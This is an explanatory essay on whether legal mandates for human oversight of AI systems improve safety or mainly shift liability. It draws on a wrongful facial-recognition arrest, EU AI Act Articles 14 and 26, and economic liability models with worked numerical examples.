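# Human oversight mandates for AI: do they buy safety or only shift blame?

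## What oversight mandates require, and of whom

An oversight mandate is a legal requirement that a person be able to monitor, override or stop an AI system, or approve its outputs before anyone acts on them. Canada requires a human to make the final decision when federal agencies use algorithms in matters of high social impact. Washington State requires "meaningful human review" of high-impact government decisions that involve facial recognition. The European Union's AI Act places similar duties on both public bodies and private companies, in fields from hiring to migration. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) collected 41 policies of this kind from around the world.

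All of these mandates are based on the expectation that a person who checks a machine will stop some of its mistakes. But a person who signs off on a decision can also be blamed for it, whether or not the checking works. A recent arrest in the United States shows how oversight can provide someone to blame without preventing a mistake.

In 2025 police in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps for bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, a place she said she had never been. Surveillance footage showed a woman using a fake military ID to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars. According to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026), facial recognition software used by police in neighbouring West Fargo gave Lipps as a potential match, and they passed the lead to Fargo, where a detective compared the images. Clearview AI made the software. According to PPC Land, the detective wrote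 in court documents that Lipps matched the suspect in facial features, body type and hairstyle, and nobody from the department contacted her before the arrest. She spent about six months in jail. Her lawyer then produced bank records that placed her in Tennessee on the dates of the fraud, and the case ended eleven days after prosecutors learned of them, according to IBTimes UK's *AI News*.

The detective could have prevented this by telephoning Lipps or looking for the bank records that eventually settled the matter. The department could have forbidden arrests based on a match alone, and Clearview AI could perhaps have made a weak match look weaker on the screen. A human reviewer could certainly have stopped the error, because the West Fargo police did. KSJB reported that the software also produced Lipps's name in a similar case there, and that the police declined to charge her because they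 thought the AI identification was insufficient evidence by itself.

Lipps is seeking $10 million from the City of Fargo and the investigator, according to *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective* (Coen, 2026). By early December 2026 the city had asked the federal court to dismiss the case, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident's $10 million suit* (2026). Neither report names Clearview AI as a defendant. In a similar earlier case, Robert Williams sued the detective, the city and the police chief after Detroit police arrested him on a false match, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*. The city settled for $300,000 and a change in its rules, White (2024) reported for the Associated Press.

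A federal judge in Kentucky let a similar suit against a detective go ahead in November 2026. The complaint alleges that the department's own policy already treated facial recognition as a source of leads only, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). If the complaint is right, the match went unchecked despite that policy.

### The parties and what they owe

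The *AI firm* is the company that develops and sells the system, which in Fargo was Clearview AI. The *user* is the organisation or professional that uses the system, in this case the police. The *overseer* is the individual who checks the system, often the user's employee, and in this case the detective. EU law calls the AI firm the "provider" and the user the "deployer".

*Care* is any effort or spending that lowers the chance or size of harm, such as testing by the AI firm or a phone call by the detective. Some care is hidden from courts, which can see that a reviewer signed a form but seldom how thorough her review was.

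Under *strict liability*, a party pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. Under *negligence*, it pays only if it took less care than the law required. Under strict liability, Fargo would owe Lipps money even if its investigation had been flawless. Under negligence, it would owe her nothing if the detective had made every inquiry the law requires. Her actual suit is a civil-rights claim, which has its own tests. A party gains *legal cover* when its legal exposure (the payments and penalties it can expect to face) falls without a matching fall in expected harm, which is the probability of harm multiplied by its size.

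### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

The Act's oversight duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, which are safety components of regulated products and systems for listed sensitive uses. The European Commission estimated that these make up 5 to 15 percent of AI systems on the EU market (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*).

Article 14 concerns the product. Under the wording on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the AI firm must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The firm can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the user to carry out, or do both, in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. It must supply the system in a form that enables the overseer, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

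- understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and spot anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

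These are all abilities. An overseer who has all five and never exercises one of them leaves the AI firm fully compliant.

Laux and Ruschemeier believe the item on automation bias is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they think the drafters gave the duty to the wrong party, or at least to only one of the right ones. The AI firm must enable awareness of the bias, but the bias arises at the user's premises, where the overseer works, and its causes include motivation and organisation as well as screen design. A firm that prints a warning in the manual still cannot give a tired caseworker more time per file. Enforcement also looks hard, since a regulator who wants to show that an overseer deferred too much often has no agreed correct answer to compare the decision with. The European Parliament anticipated some of these problems. Its opinion during the drafting noted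 that a human in the loop is not a feasible corrective in all cases, but the final recitals omit this caution.

Article 14 goes further for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. The user may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. This is the closest the Act comes to prescribing an actual check, and it seems suited to a case like Lipps's. However, the requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A European police force could therefore let a single detective act on a match. Article 26 would still bar the force from basing a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the output of a system that identifies people from recordings after the event.

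Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a user must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The user must also follow the AI firm's instructions, monitor the system and keep the system's logs for at least six months. If the user has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the AI firm and the authorities and suspend use. The user can decide how to organise its own resources for oversight.

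That freedom is wide, because neither article sets a minimum time per case, a maximum caseload or a required *catch rate*, the share of the system's errors that the overseer detects and stops. A piece for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, said that as a result, teams asked for evidence of human oversight point to an organisational chart and assume that it will be enough.

None of this binds anyone yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them. Its preamble cites late technical standards and slow preparation by national governments. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the listed fields and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. They cover the part of the Act that contains both articles, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI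 has been published* explains. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service last updated on 21 October 2026, gives the same dates. By then the standards bodies had published one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. AI firms are therefore designing for "effective" oversight without an official standard defining it.

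### The case for mandates, and Green's case against

A system that is right nearly every time still fails on unusual cases, and a person often has the one piece of information the system lacks, such as Lipps's bank records. Green also cites some evidence from practice, an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

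Twelve of the policies in Green's survey also let a person who has received a fully automated decision ask for a human to reconsider it. This right is valuable to people who are wrongly accused, even if it barely changes the overall error rate, but it helps only those who know about it and can endure the wait.

Perhaps the strongest argument for oversight mandates is their effect on the AI firm before the sale. Under Article 14, the firm cannot market a high-risk product that nobody can interpret or interrupt, whether or not any overseer later pays attention. The reporting duty in Article 26 could also help, since one alert overseer who finds and reports a defect can protect people when other users' overseers would have missed it.

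Green's survey is the best-known critique of these mandates. It covers 41 documents: 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about risk-assessment tools in American criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, and fourteen stress human discretion. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, to keep reviewers from rubber-stamping the output, but none defines the term precisely.

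Green first objects that people cannot do the job. An agency can get around a ban on "solely" automated decisions by adding a nominal reviewer, and even a reviewer with real discretion does not reliably help. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct at three times the true rate. When American judges depart from risk scores, they often do so to detain people the tool would release, and they are harsher when the defendant is Black. Explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations, and training reduces automation bias without removing it. Green sees a structural problem behind these findings: an agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to judge its predictions, which is harder than their original task.

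Green also objects that mandates legitimize faulty systems and make it unclear who is accountable for them. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, provided they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because the score is worth using only if it changes sentences, and in that case the court's concerns about its accuracy still apply.

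The Williams arrest in Detroit is his example of blame being passed down to frontline workers. The three technology companies behind the system blamed its operators, and the police chief blamed sloppy detective work, although he had earlier admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

Green shows convincingly that legislators adopted mandates without evidence that they work. But he does not compare harm before and after a mandate, and his evidence on human performance mostly concerns people using prediction tools under whatever conditions they happened to have. West Fargo's refusal to charge Lipps is a single case, but it shows that reviewers can respond quite differently to the same output. Detroit only partly fits Green's account of accountability. The detective and a commanding officer were disciplined, as he would expect, but the city paid the settlement and had to change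 its rules. The technology companies were not among the defendants. Green opposes letting algorithms decide alone. He wants agencies to show publicly, before they adopt a system, that it is fit for the decision and that the proposed oversight works.

### Safety or cover

The argument so far mixes harm with legal exposure, and the two should be considered separately. A mandate buys safety if it reduces expected harm by more than the oversight costs. It gives a party legal cover if it reduces that party's exposure without a matching reduction in harm, and the same mandate can do both.

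Suppose a system issues 10,000 decisions a year and gets 1 percent wrong, and each error costs its victim €5,000. Expected harm is €500,000. Overseers catch 30 of the 100 errors but also wrongly override 20 correct decisions, at €1,000 each, so harm falls to €370,000. If the overseers' time costs €100,000, the mandate buys safety, with a net gain of €30,000. If they caught only ten errors and made the same wrongful overrides, harm would fall by only €30,000 and the mandate would fail the test.

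Suppose also that the AI firm used to owe victims the whole €500,000, but that the law sends every claim to the user once an overseer is in place. The firm's liability falls by €500,000 while harm falls by €130,000, so the mandate improves safety but also shifts liability for the remaining €370,000 of harm from the firm to the user. Whether real law does this depends on other rules, including the EU's Product Liability Directive.

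The firm may then respond by testing less. If the error rate rises to 1.4 percent as a result, overseers who still catch 30 percent of errors will miss 98 of them, and expected harm, including harm from wrongful overrides, will be €510,000. That is more than with no overseer, and the user still pays €100,000 a year for the review.

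## How liability rules divide care between the AI firm and the user

An AI firm that escapes liability may test less, but a user that becomes liable in its place has more reason to check the output. Whether total harm falls depends on how strongly each responds and how much harm their care prevents. Economists study this with a standard model of accidents. Shavell (2005) surveys it in *Liability for Accidents* and credits John Brown with proving the main results in 1973.

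### The model

Suppose the AI firm spends x on care for each use of its system, and the user spends y. Both amounts include the money value of effort, so a minute of a caseworker's attention counts towards y. The probability of an accident, p(x, y), falls as either party takes more care, and an accident causes harm H. The social aim is to minimise the cost of care plus expected harm:

x + y + p(x, y)H

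In Shavell's version, the second party is the victim, such as a pedestrian who can look before crossing. Here, the second party is the user, and the victim can do nothing to prevent the harm, as was true of Lipps. A pedestrian bears her own injuries if nobody else pays for them, so she has a reason to be careful under almost any rule, while a user bears a stranger's loss only if the law makes it pay.

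The total is smallest when the last euro each party spends on care lowers expected harm by one euro. In symbols, −(∂p/∂x)H = 1 for the firm and −(∂p/∂y)H = 1 for the user, where ∂p/∂x is the change in the accident probability per extra euro of firm care. Since p depends on both x and y, the right amount of care for one party depends on how much the other takes.

American courts have a rougher test, the Learned Hand formula, which Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A party is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm and L the size of the loss. Taken literally, the formula requires too much care, because few precautions remove the whole risk. If P instead stands for the amount by which the precaution would reduce the probability of harm, the formula matches the condition above.

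In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin applies the formula to human reviewers. Htin argues that if a hospital buys a tool because it detects tumours that doctors cannot see, the burden of verifying its output "effectively approaches infinity". It seems more accurate to say that the burden is ordinary but the check has no benefit, because a doctor who cannot see the tumour does not lower the probability of error, however long she looks. The formula would not require the check on either reading, but the second makes it clearer that more time or staff would not help.

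### A worked example

Suppose an accident does €100 of harm to a third party. For each use of the system, care costs the AI firm €2.50 and the user €1.

| Who takes care | Chance of accident | Cost of care | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10% | €0 | €10 | €10 |
| AI firm only | 4% | €2.50 | €4 | €6.50 |
| User only | 5% | €1 | €5 | €6 |
| Both | 2% | €3.50 | €2 | €5.50 |

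Both the firm and the user should take care. Each party's care is worth less when the other is already careful, but it still saves more than it costs. If the user is already checking, the firm's care cuts the chance of an accident from 5 to 2 percent, which saves €3 in expected harm and costs €2.50. If the firm is already testing, the user's care cuts the chance from 4 to 2 percent, which saves €2 and costs €1.

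The example also shows a weakness in the popular argument that liability should rest on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Htin uses this principle, from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, to argue that AI firms should pay to make their systems interpretable, since otherwise every user has to pay for more oversight. But Shavell points out that the principle assumes either party alone could prevent the accident. In the table, the user is the cheaper avoider, but relying on the user alone wastes €0.50 per use.

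Now consider three liability rules.

Under *strict liability for the firm*, the firm pays for every accident. It would pay €2.50 plus €4 if it tests and €10 if it doesn't, so it tests. The user pays nothing for accidents whether or not it checks, so it skips the €1 check. The total cost is €6.50.

Under *liability for the user*, the user checks, because checking costs €1 and leaves €5 of expected harm, compared with €10 without checking. If buyers cannot tell a well-tested system from a poorly tested one, they will not pay €2.50 more for testing, and a firm that tests anyway loses money. The firm therefore does not test, and the total cost is €6. This is better than strict firm liability, but only because the user's care costs so little.

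Under *firm liability with a defence*, the firm pays unless the user was careless, in which case the user pays. A careful user spends €1, while a careless one can expect to pay at least €4, so the user checks. The firm then faces costs of €4.50 (€2.50 plus €2) if it tests and €5 if it does not, so it tests. Adding the user's €1 brings the total cost to €5.50, the lowest available.

The defence works only if courts can tell whether the user was careful. If they never can, the defence never succeeds, and the total returns to €6.50. If they accept a signature as proof of care, the user will sign without reading, and the total will be €6.50 plus the cost of signing.

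Reversing the roles gives a rule that does not require courts to observe the user's care. The firm pays if it was careless, and otherwise the user pays. The firm tests, because €2.50 is less than the €5 it would otherwise expect to owe. The user bears the remaining risk, so it checks, because €1 plus €2 is less than €4, even though no court could find out whether it did. The total is again €5.50. Courts now have to judge only the firm's care, and testing at least tends to leave records. Shavell notes more generally that under any of the standard rules for two-party accidents, courts must be able to work out the right level of care for at least one side.

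The firm and the user could in theory reach €5.50 by contract under any of these rules. A strictly liable firm could offer a discount of €1.50 to users who check, since each check saves it €2 and costs the user €1. However, the firm would need a way to know whether those users had checked. Li, Faure and Havu (2022) argue in *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm* that bargaining over AI risks fails because the parties along the supply chain have different information about the system, and many victims have no contract with any of them.

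### When the price makes the firm careful

User liability worked badly in the case above because the buyer could not see how careful the firm was. *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2005) shows how well it can work when the buyer can see this. Hay and Spier had guns and lawnmowers in mind, but AI fits their model fairly well, in which a manufacturer sells a product, a customer uses it, and someone else gets hurt.

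In the model, competing manufacturers each offer a product at a given price and level of safety. Users see both, decide how much to buy, and then decide how carefully to use it. If users can pay for any harm in full, making them alone liable gives the best possible outcome. In the example, a tested system costs the user an extra €2.50 in price, €1 for checking and €2 in expected damages, for a total of €5.50. An untested system would cost €6, so the user buys the tested one. The firm tests because users want tested systems, even though it never pays damages to victims. The user also bears the full social cost of each use, so it does not overuse the system.

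Hay and Spier assume that buyers observe safety perfectly. A police department choosing face recognition software can't observe it nearly that well, because it would need error rates on images like its own. In the example, reliable public test results would be worth €0.50 per use, the difference between €6 and €5.50, even with no change in who is liable.

Their other condition is that the user can pay in full. When it cannot, they find that the best form of strict liability has the user pay as much as it can and the manufacturer pay the rest, which they call residual-manufacturer liability. If a user with only €60 is solely liable, its cheapest choice is to buy the untested system and check the output, for a total cost of €6. If the firm owes the other €40, the price of an untested system rises by the firm's expected damages, the user prefers the tested one, and the total cost falls to €5.50.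 The difference is larger for a user with only €10. If that user is solely liable, it neither checks nor pays for testing, and the total cost is €10. If the firm owes the rest, the firm tests and the total cost is €6.50, though the user still does not check.

Splitting the damages is less effective if buyers cannot see the firm's testing. When the firm has €40 at stake and the user checks, testing costs the firm €2.50 but saves it only €1.20 in expected damages, so the firm does not test and the total goes back to €6.

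Hay and Spier also find a drawback to residual liability when customers differ. In their example, a product costs $10 to make. Ninety-nine percent of customers do no harm with it and value it at $12.99, while 1 percent cause $300 of harm each and value it at $310.01. None of them can pay damages. If the manufacturer must pay, it has to charge $13 to cover the average harm, and the harmless customers leave. The price then rises to $310, and only the harmful 1 percent buy. An AI firm that cannot distinguish careful hospitals from careless ones would have a milder form of this problem.

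In a footnote, they base the order of payment, user before manufacturer, on the assumption that buyers can see what they are buying but manufacturers cannot see how people use it. For AI sold as an online service, the reverse may be true. The firm can record how long each output stayed on the screen and how often anyone changed it, while the buyer may know very little about how the firm trained or tested the system. That weakens the case for making the user pay first, although time on screen is only a rough sign of attention.

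### Parties who cannot pay, or whom nobody sues

A party is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. To that person, a liability of $100,000 is no worse than one of $30,000, so he will take too little care and will take up risky activities that he would avoid if he had to pay for all the harm they caused. A small AI firm whose product thousands of organisations use can be judgment-proof, and an individual overseer nearly always is.

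This problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose the firm in the example is already testing. Under strict liability, checking lowers the user's chance of having to pay from 4 to 2 percent, so it is worth more than €1 only to a user who has more than €50. Under negligence, checking removes the user's liability, so it is worth more than €1 to any user who has more than €25. But a careful user avoids liability only if the court can tell that it was careful.

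Even a rich user has too little reason to check if its victims seldom sue. If only 40 percent of accidents lead to a successful claim, checking costs a strictly liable user €1 but saves it only €0.80. In AI, this may well be a more common problem than users who can't pay damages, since someone rejected by hiring software may never learn that the software made a mistake.

Insurance helps less than one might expect. If the man with $30,000 buys full cover for $100,000, seven-tenths of his premium pays for losses he would never have borne himself, so he may reasonably decline. If the law compels him to buy it, he will take the right amount of care provided the insurer can see how careful he is and adjusts the premium accordingly. If the insurer cannot see this, full cover leaves him with no financial reason to take care. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with a nuclear plant,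 whose insurer cannot tell how well it trains its operators. Similarly, an insurer of human oversight could confirm that a reviewer exists and has a certificate, but would struggle to find out whether she reads the files.

Shavell considers several other remedies. A minimum asset requirement keeps out parties who could never pay, but it also excludes some who could cover the expected harm and would take reasonable care. Criminal penalties deter people who have nothing to lose financially, but at a high cost to society. Making a wealthier party liable for harm a poorer one causes works to the extent that the wealthier party can control the poorer one's behavior. This is the usual argument for making employers liable for their staff, and it suggests that claims over a careless review should be brought against the hospital or agency, which sets the caseload, rather than the reviewer.

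### Attention, and other care that courts cannot see

A court can find a party negligent only for failing to do something that the court can observe, so a party that wants only to avoid liability will neglect care that the court can't observe. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. Under strict liability, the driver pays for an accident whether or not they checked the mirror, so they will check it as often as it is worth checking.

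It follows that whoever has the most important hidden care should be strictly liable. But both parties have some. The user's is attention, and the firm's includes how hard its engineers looked for failures that no standard test covers. One option is to make both parties pay the full €100, one to the victim and the other to the state. (Shavell mentions a similar scheme for injurers and victims.) Each would then take care without any court examining its conduct. But every use would cost the two parties €7.50 in total, while its social cost is €5.50, so people would give up some worthwhile uses unless the state returned the money. The firm and the user would also share a strong interest in concealing accidents.

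*Res Ipsa Loquitur and Compliance Error* (Grady, 1994) separates durable precautions, which a party puts in place once, from non-durable ones, which someone has to repeat every time. A stop button is durable, but someone has to keep watching for the moment to press it. Even conscientious people inevitably lapse in such repeated tasks, and Grady calls these lapses compliance errors. A reviewer who handles 200 files a day and gives proper attention to 99 percent of them still neglects two. Eliminating those two lapses might cost more than it saves, yet if one of them leads to harm and the victim can prove it, a court will probably call it negligence. For non-durable precautions, negligence can therefore come close to strict liability when there is proof of the lapse, and close to no liability at all when the lapse leaves no trace, as in most desk reviews.

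Durable care also becomes cheaper per use with scale. Suppose the firm's €2.50 comes from a single €2,500 test programme spread over 1,000 uses. At 10,000 uses, the programme costs €0.25 per use and is clearly worth running. At 100 uses, it costs €25 per use and is not worth running. The user's attention costs €1 per use at any volume. The firm's share of efficient care therefore grows as a system spreads, although the user's check remains worthwhile in this example because it still saves €2.

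A negligence rule also fails to control how much people do, which economists call the activity level. If the firm and the user are both careful, they spend €3.50 per use between them and the victim bears the other €2 in expected harm. The user will then run the system on a task worth €4 to it, even though the total cost is €5.50. An agency whose staff check every file properly may still be sending too many files through the system. If either the firm or the user is strictly liable for the remaining harm, the user pays the €2 through a higher price or in expected damages, and drops the €4 task.

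Models built specifically for AI go further by making the user's decision to check depend on what the user believes about the system.

### What a mandate can add to liability

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four considerations in choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the parties could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue them, and what each system costs to run. For AI oversight, some of these favour liability and others favour regulation. A hospital knows its patients and workflow better than a regulator does, which favours liability. Liability is also cheaper to administer in one respect, because courts act only after harm, while a regulator has to supervise everyone. But the case for regulation is stronger when victims never discover the error or the AI firm is too small to pay for the harm.

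It is often best to combine liability and regulation. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, supposes that parties know how much harm they could cause but the regulator does not, so it has to set one standard for everybody. In his numerical example, the potential harm ranges from $10,000 to $100,000. With regulation alone, the best standard is $86.12 of care, which is too much for anyone who would cause less than $55,000 of harm and too little for anyone who would cause more.

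Adding liability lowers the best standard from $86.12 to $70 if each party has $80,000 and victims sue 90 percent of the time. The lower standard affects only parties who would cause less than about $13,000 of harm, because fear of liability leads the rest to do more than it requires. If each party has $60,000 and victims sue half the time, liability is too weak to add anything, and the best standard stays at $86.12. A mandate should therefore be a modest minimum where liability works well and stricter elsewhere.

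Shavell assumes, however, that the regulator can enforce whatever level of care it chooses, which is only partly true for human oversight. An inspector can verify that a reviewer is present, trained and authorised to reject an output, which is roughly what Article 26 of the AI Act requires. An inspector can also check most of what Article 14 requires of the firm, because those duties mostly concern durable features of the product. But an inspector cannot verify how much attention a reviewer gave to a particular file.

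Suppose €0.30 of the user's €1 pays for the reviewer to be present and €0.70 pays for her to read the case. A mandate can ensure only that she is present. If the firm is strictly liable and the user has nothing at stake, she will be present but will not read. Whether the mandate is worth having then depends on how much she catches without reading. If she catches nothing, the mandate raises the total from €6.50 to €6.80. If she catches glaring errors at a glance and the chance of an accident falls from 4 to 3.5 percent, the total drops to €6.30 and the mandate is worth having.

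Tying liability closely to the mandate can make matters worse. Sarel, in *Restraining ChatGPT*, warned that the EU's early proposals could lead companies to do more than the regulations require simply to avoid liability. In human oversight, the extra effort would tend to go into what an inspector or a court can see, such as more reviewers and fuller logs, rather than into closer reading.

Suppose next that courts respond to the mandate by moving all liability from the firm to the user, and that buyers cannot see the firm's testing. The firm will then stop testing. A user who can pay damages will make sure the reviewer reads, and the total will be €6, which is an improvement on €6.50 even though the firm gains legal cover. A user with only €10 will not bother to have her read, and the total will be €10.30. The total will also be €10.30, even with wealthy parties, if complying with the mandate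 protects both the firm and the user from liability. Shavell notes that, as a general legal principle, complying with regulation does not provide such immunity.

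## When a liable user chooses to check the AI

In the worked example above, the user's check halved the chance of an accident whether or not the firm had tested its system. In practice, the value of checking depends on how often the AI is wrong, and a user who knows this will check some systems and trust others. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) analyses that choice and how it affects the AI firm's spending on accuracy.

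### The surgeon and the AI

In their model, the user is an expert, such as a doctor, lawyer or architect, who must choose between a safe action and a risky one. For example, a surgeon can either prescribe an established drug or operate. The drug earns her nothing extra and harms nobody. Operating earns her V, but with probability q it harms the patient. If it does, the patient loses H and the surgeon loses d, which covers the damage to her reputation and her own concern for the patient. The law determines who pays H, but the surgeon always bears d.

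She can ask an AI system whether to operate. With probability a, called its accuracy, the system has sound information and gives the right answer. Otherwise it hallucinates, which in this model means its answer is a coin flip. The answer is therefore right with probability a + (1 − a)/2, or (1 + a)/2. An accuracy of 0.5 means the AI is right 75 percent of the time, and an accuracy of 0.9 means 95 percent.

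The surgeon can check the answer at a cost of k. If the AI has hallucinated, the check reveals this with probability m. It never flags a sound answer, but it also doesn't tell her the right answer. If she discovers a hallucination, she is left with her original probability q that surgery will do harm.

The order of moves is:

1. Chance determines whether surgery would harm the patient, and nobody observes this.
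2. The AI firm decides how much to spend on raising accuracy above a publicly known baseline, and sets a price. The surgeon sees the price but not the spending.
3. The surgeon decides whether to buy the system. If she buys it, she gets a recommendation and decides whether to check it.
4. She operates or prescribes the drug.

De Chiara and colleagues set V = 4, d = 4, H = 20, q = 0.3, m = 0.8 and k = 0.2 for one of their graphs. These illustrative values are easier to picture as thousands of euros. An operation earns the surgeon €4,000, a harmful one costs the patient €20,000 and the surgeon €4,000 in lost reputation, and checking the AI costs €200. If she had to pay for the harm and had no AI, she would lose €3,200 on average by operating (0.3 × €24,000, less the €4,000 she earns), so she would prescribe the drug instead.

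### What she checks when she is liable

Suppose the surgeon pays for any harm. She never checks a recommendation not to operate, because she would not operate even if it proved to be a hallucination. But if a check shows that a recommendation to operate is a hallucination, she cancels the operation and saves an average of €3,200. The check costs €200 and finds 80 percent of hallucinations, so it is worth doing if more than about 8 percent of the recommendations to operate are hallucinations.

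Let N stand for the average loss from operating without information, so that N = q(H + d) − V = 3.2. The accuracy above which she stops checking is then

(mN − k) / (mN − k + 2(1 − q)k) = 2.36 / 2.64 ≈ 0.89

There is also a lower limit. If the AI is bad enough, even a recommendation that passes the check is too likely to be a hallucination that she missed. The accuracy below which she ignores the AI is

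((1 − m)N + k) / ((1 − m)N + k + 2(1 − q)(V − k)) = 0.84 / 6.16 ≈ 0.14

So she checks only when accuracy lies between about 0.14 and 0.89, meaning the AI is right between 57 and 95 percent of the time. Below that range she does not act on its advice, and above it she follows the advice unchecked. If she couldn't check, she would operate on the AI's word only if its accuracy were at least 0.36, so between 0.14 and 0.36 she uses the AI only because she can check it. The range also depends on the cost of checking. Halving the cost to €100 raises the upper limit to 0.95, and above about €1,400 she never checks.

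In an example with 1,000 patients and an accuracy of 0.5, surgery would harm 300 of the patients. The AI recommends operating on 600, including 75 whom surgery would harm. Of those 600 recommendations, 250 are hallucinations. The surgeon catches 200 of these by checking and cancels the operations, of which 60 would have done harm and 140 would have gone well.

Most of her reversals are therefore wrongful overrides, but the checking is still worthwhile. Each harmful operation she cancels saves €20,000 (the €24,000 loss minus the €4,000 she would have earned), while each good one she cancels costs only €4,000. The gain is €640,000, and the checking costs €120,000. An auditor who judged her by the share of her reversals that were right would think she was doing badly.

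A small improvement in the AI can increase harm, because she stops checking once its accuracy passes the upper limit. At an accuracy of 0.89 she still checks, and about 3 of the 1,000 patients are harmed, but at 0.90 she stops and the number rises to 15. Stopping is still the better choice by the model's accounting, because checking at 0.90 would cost €136,000 and gain only €128,000.

De Chiara and colleagues show that a liable user's decisions about checking and acting are socially efficient for any given accuracy, because in their model she bears every cost and receives every benefit. A mandate to check everything would therefore be wasteful for very accurate systems. At an accuracy of 0.99, checking every recommendation to operate would cost about €140,000 per 1,000 patients and gain about €13,000.

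### When the AI firm pays instead

Now suppose the AI firm pays H whenever the surgeon follows a recommendation to operate and the patient is harmed. She still pays H if she operates against the AI's advice. Operating without useful information then earns her €2,800 on average, since she keeps the €4,000 and has a 30 percent chance of losing €4,000 in reputation. She would want to operate even if she knew the AI had hallucinated, so she gains nothing by finding out and never checks, however accurate the AI is. If a court could learn what she had found, checking would hurt her, because she would lose the firm's protection if she discovered a hallucination.

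Reputation can partly replace liability if it matters enough. With these numbers, a surgeon protected from damages would have a reason to check only if d exceeded about €13,300. If d were €20,000, she would check systems with accuracies between 0.10 and 0.83 when the firm is liable, and between 0.25 and 0.96 when she is liable. Firm liability would then lead her to use and check some systems that are too poor to use at all, and to stop checking at too low an accuracy.

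De Chiara and colleagues also describe a case in which firm liability makes such a user too cautious, so she rejects an AI she would have used and checked if she were liable. They seem to be mistaken. She would be no worse off doing the same thing when the firm is liable, so she cannot have a new reason to reject the AI. Their conditions for this case can all hold only if a check finds more than 100 percent of hallucinations.

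### Checking as a defence

The rule closest to an oversight mandate is firm liability with a defence, which gave the lowest total cost in the earlier example. Under De Chiara and colleagues' version, which they call conditional liability, the AI firm pays for harm if the user checked the AI, and the user pays if she did not.

Its effect here depends on whether a court can verify both that the user checked and what she found. Suppose first that it can, and that a surgeon who operates after finding a hallucination loses the defence. She then checks whenever the AI's accuracy is no higher than about 0.93, and cancels the operation if she finds a hallucination.

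Suppose instead that the court can establish only that she checked. This is more realistic for most desk reviews, where the record is a signature or a click. The surgeon now checks whenever the AI's accuracy is no higher than about 0.95, which is more often than when she was simply liable. But when the check shows that the AI is unreliable, she operates anyway, because the firm will pay for any harm and the operation still earns her €2,800 on average.

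The table compares the rules for 1,000 patients at an accuracy of 0.5. Net value is the earnings from the operations minus all harm, damage to reputation and checking costs.

| Rule | Checks | Operations | Harmful operations | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon liable | 600 | 400 | 15 | €1.12m |
| AI firm liable | 0 | 600 | 75 | €0.60m |
| Defence, findings provable | 600 | 400 | 15 | €1.12m |
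| Defence, only the check provable | 600 | 600 | 75 | €0.48m |

In the last row, the surgeon checks the AI to protect herself from liability. She spends €120,000 on checks and avoids €1.5 million in damages. The checks expose 200 hallucinations but don't change what she does, so as many patients are harmed as if she had never checked. An inspector who counted checks would find her as diligent as the surgeon in the first row.

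She continues up to 0.95 to protect herself from liability, which again has nothing to do with catching errors. A check costs €200 and in effect buys her insurance from the AI firm against a possible €20,000 payment, so it is worth doing whenever the chance of harm exceeds 1 percent.

De Chiara and colleagues recognise that courts may find the better version of this defence hard to apply. Unless her reputation is at stake, the user has to prove both that she checked and that she found nothing wrong, and litigation over this could be very expensive. Another difficulty is that the user usually writes the record. A surgeon who will lose her defence if she records a hallucination has a reason to leave it out.

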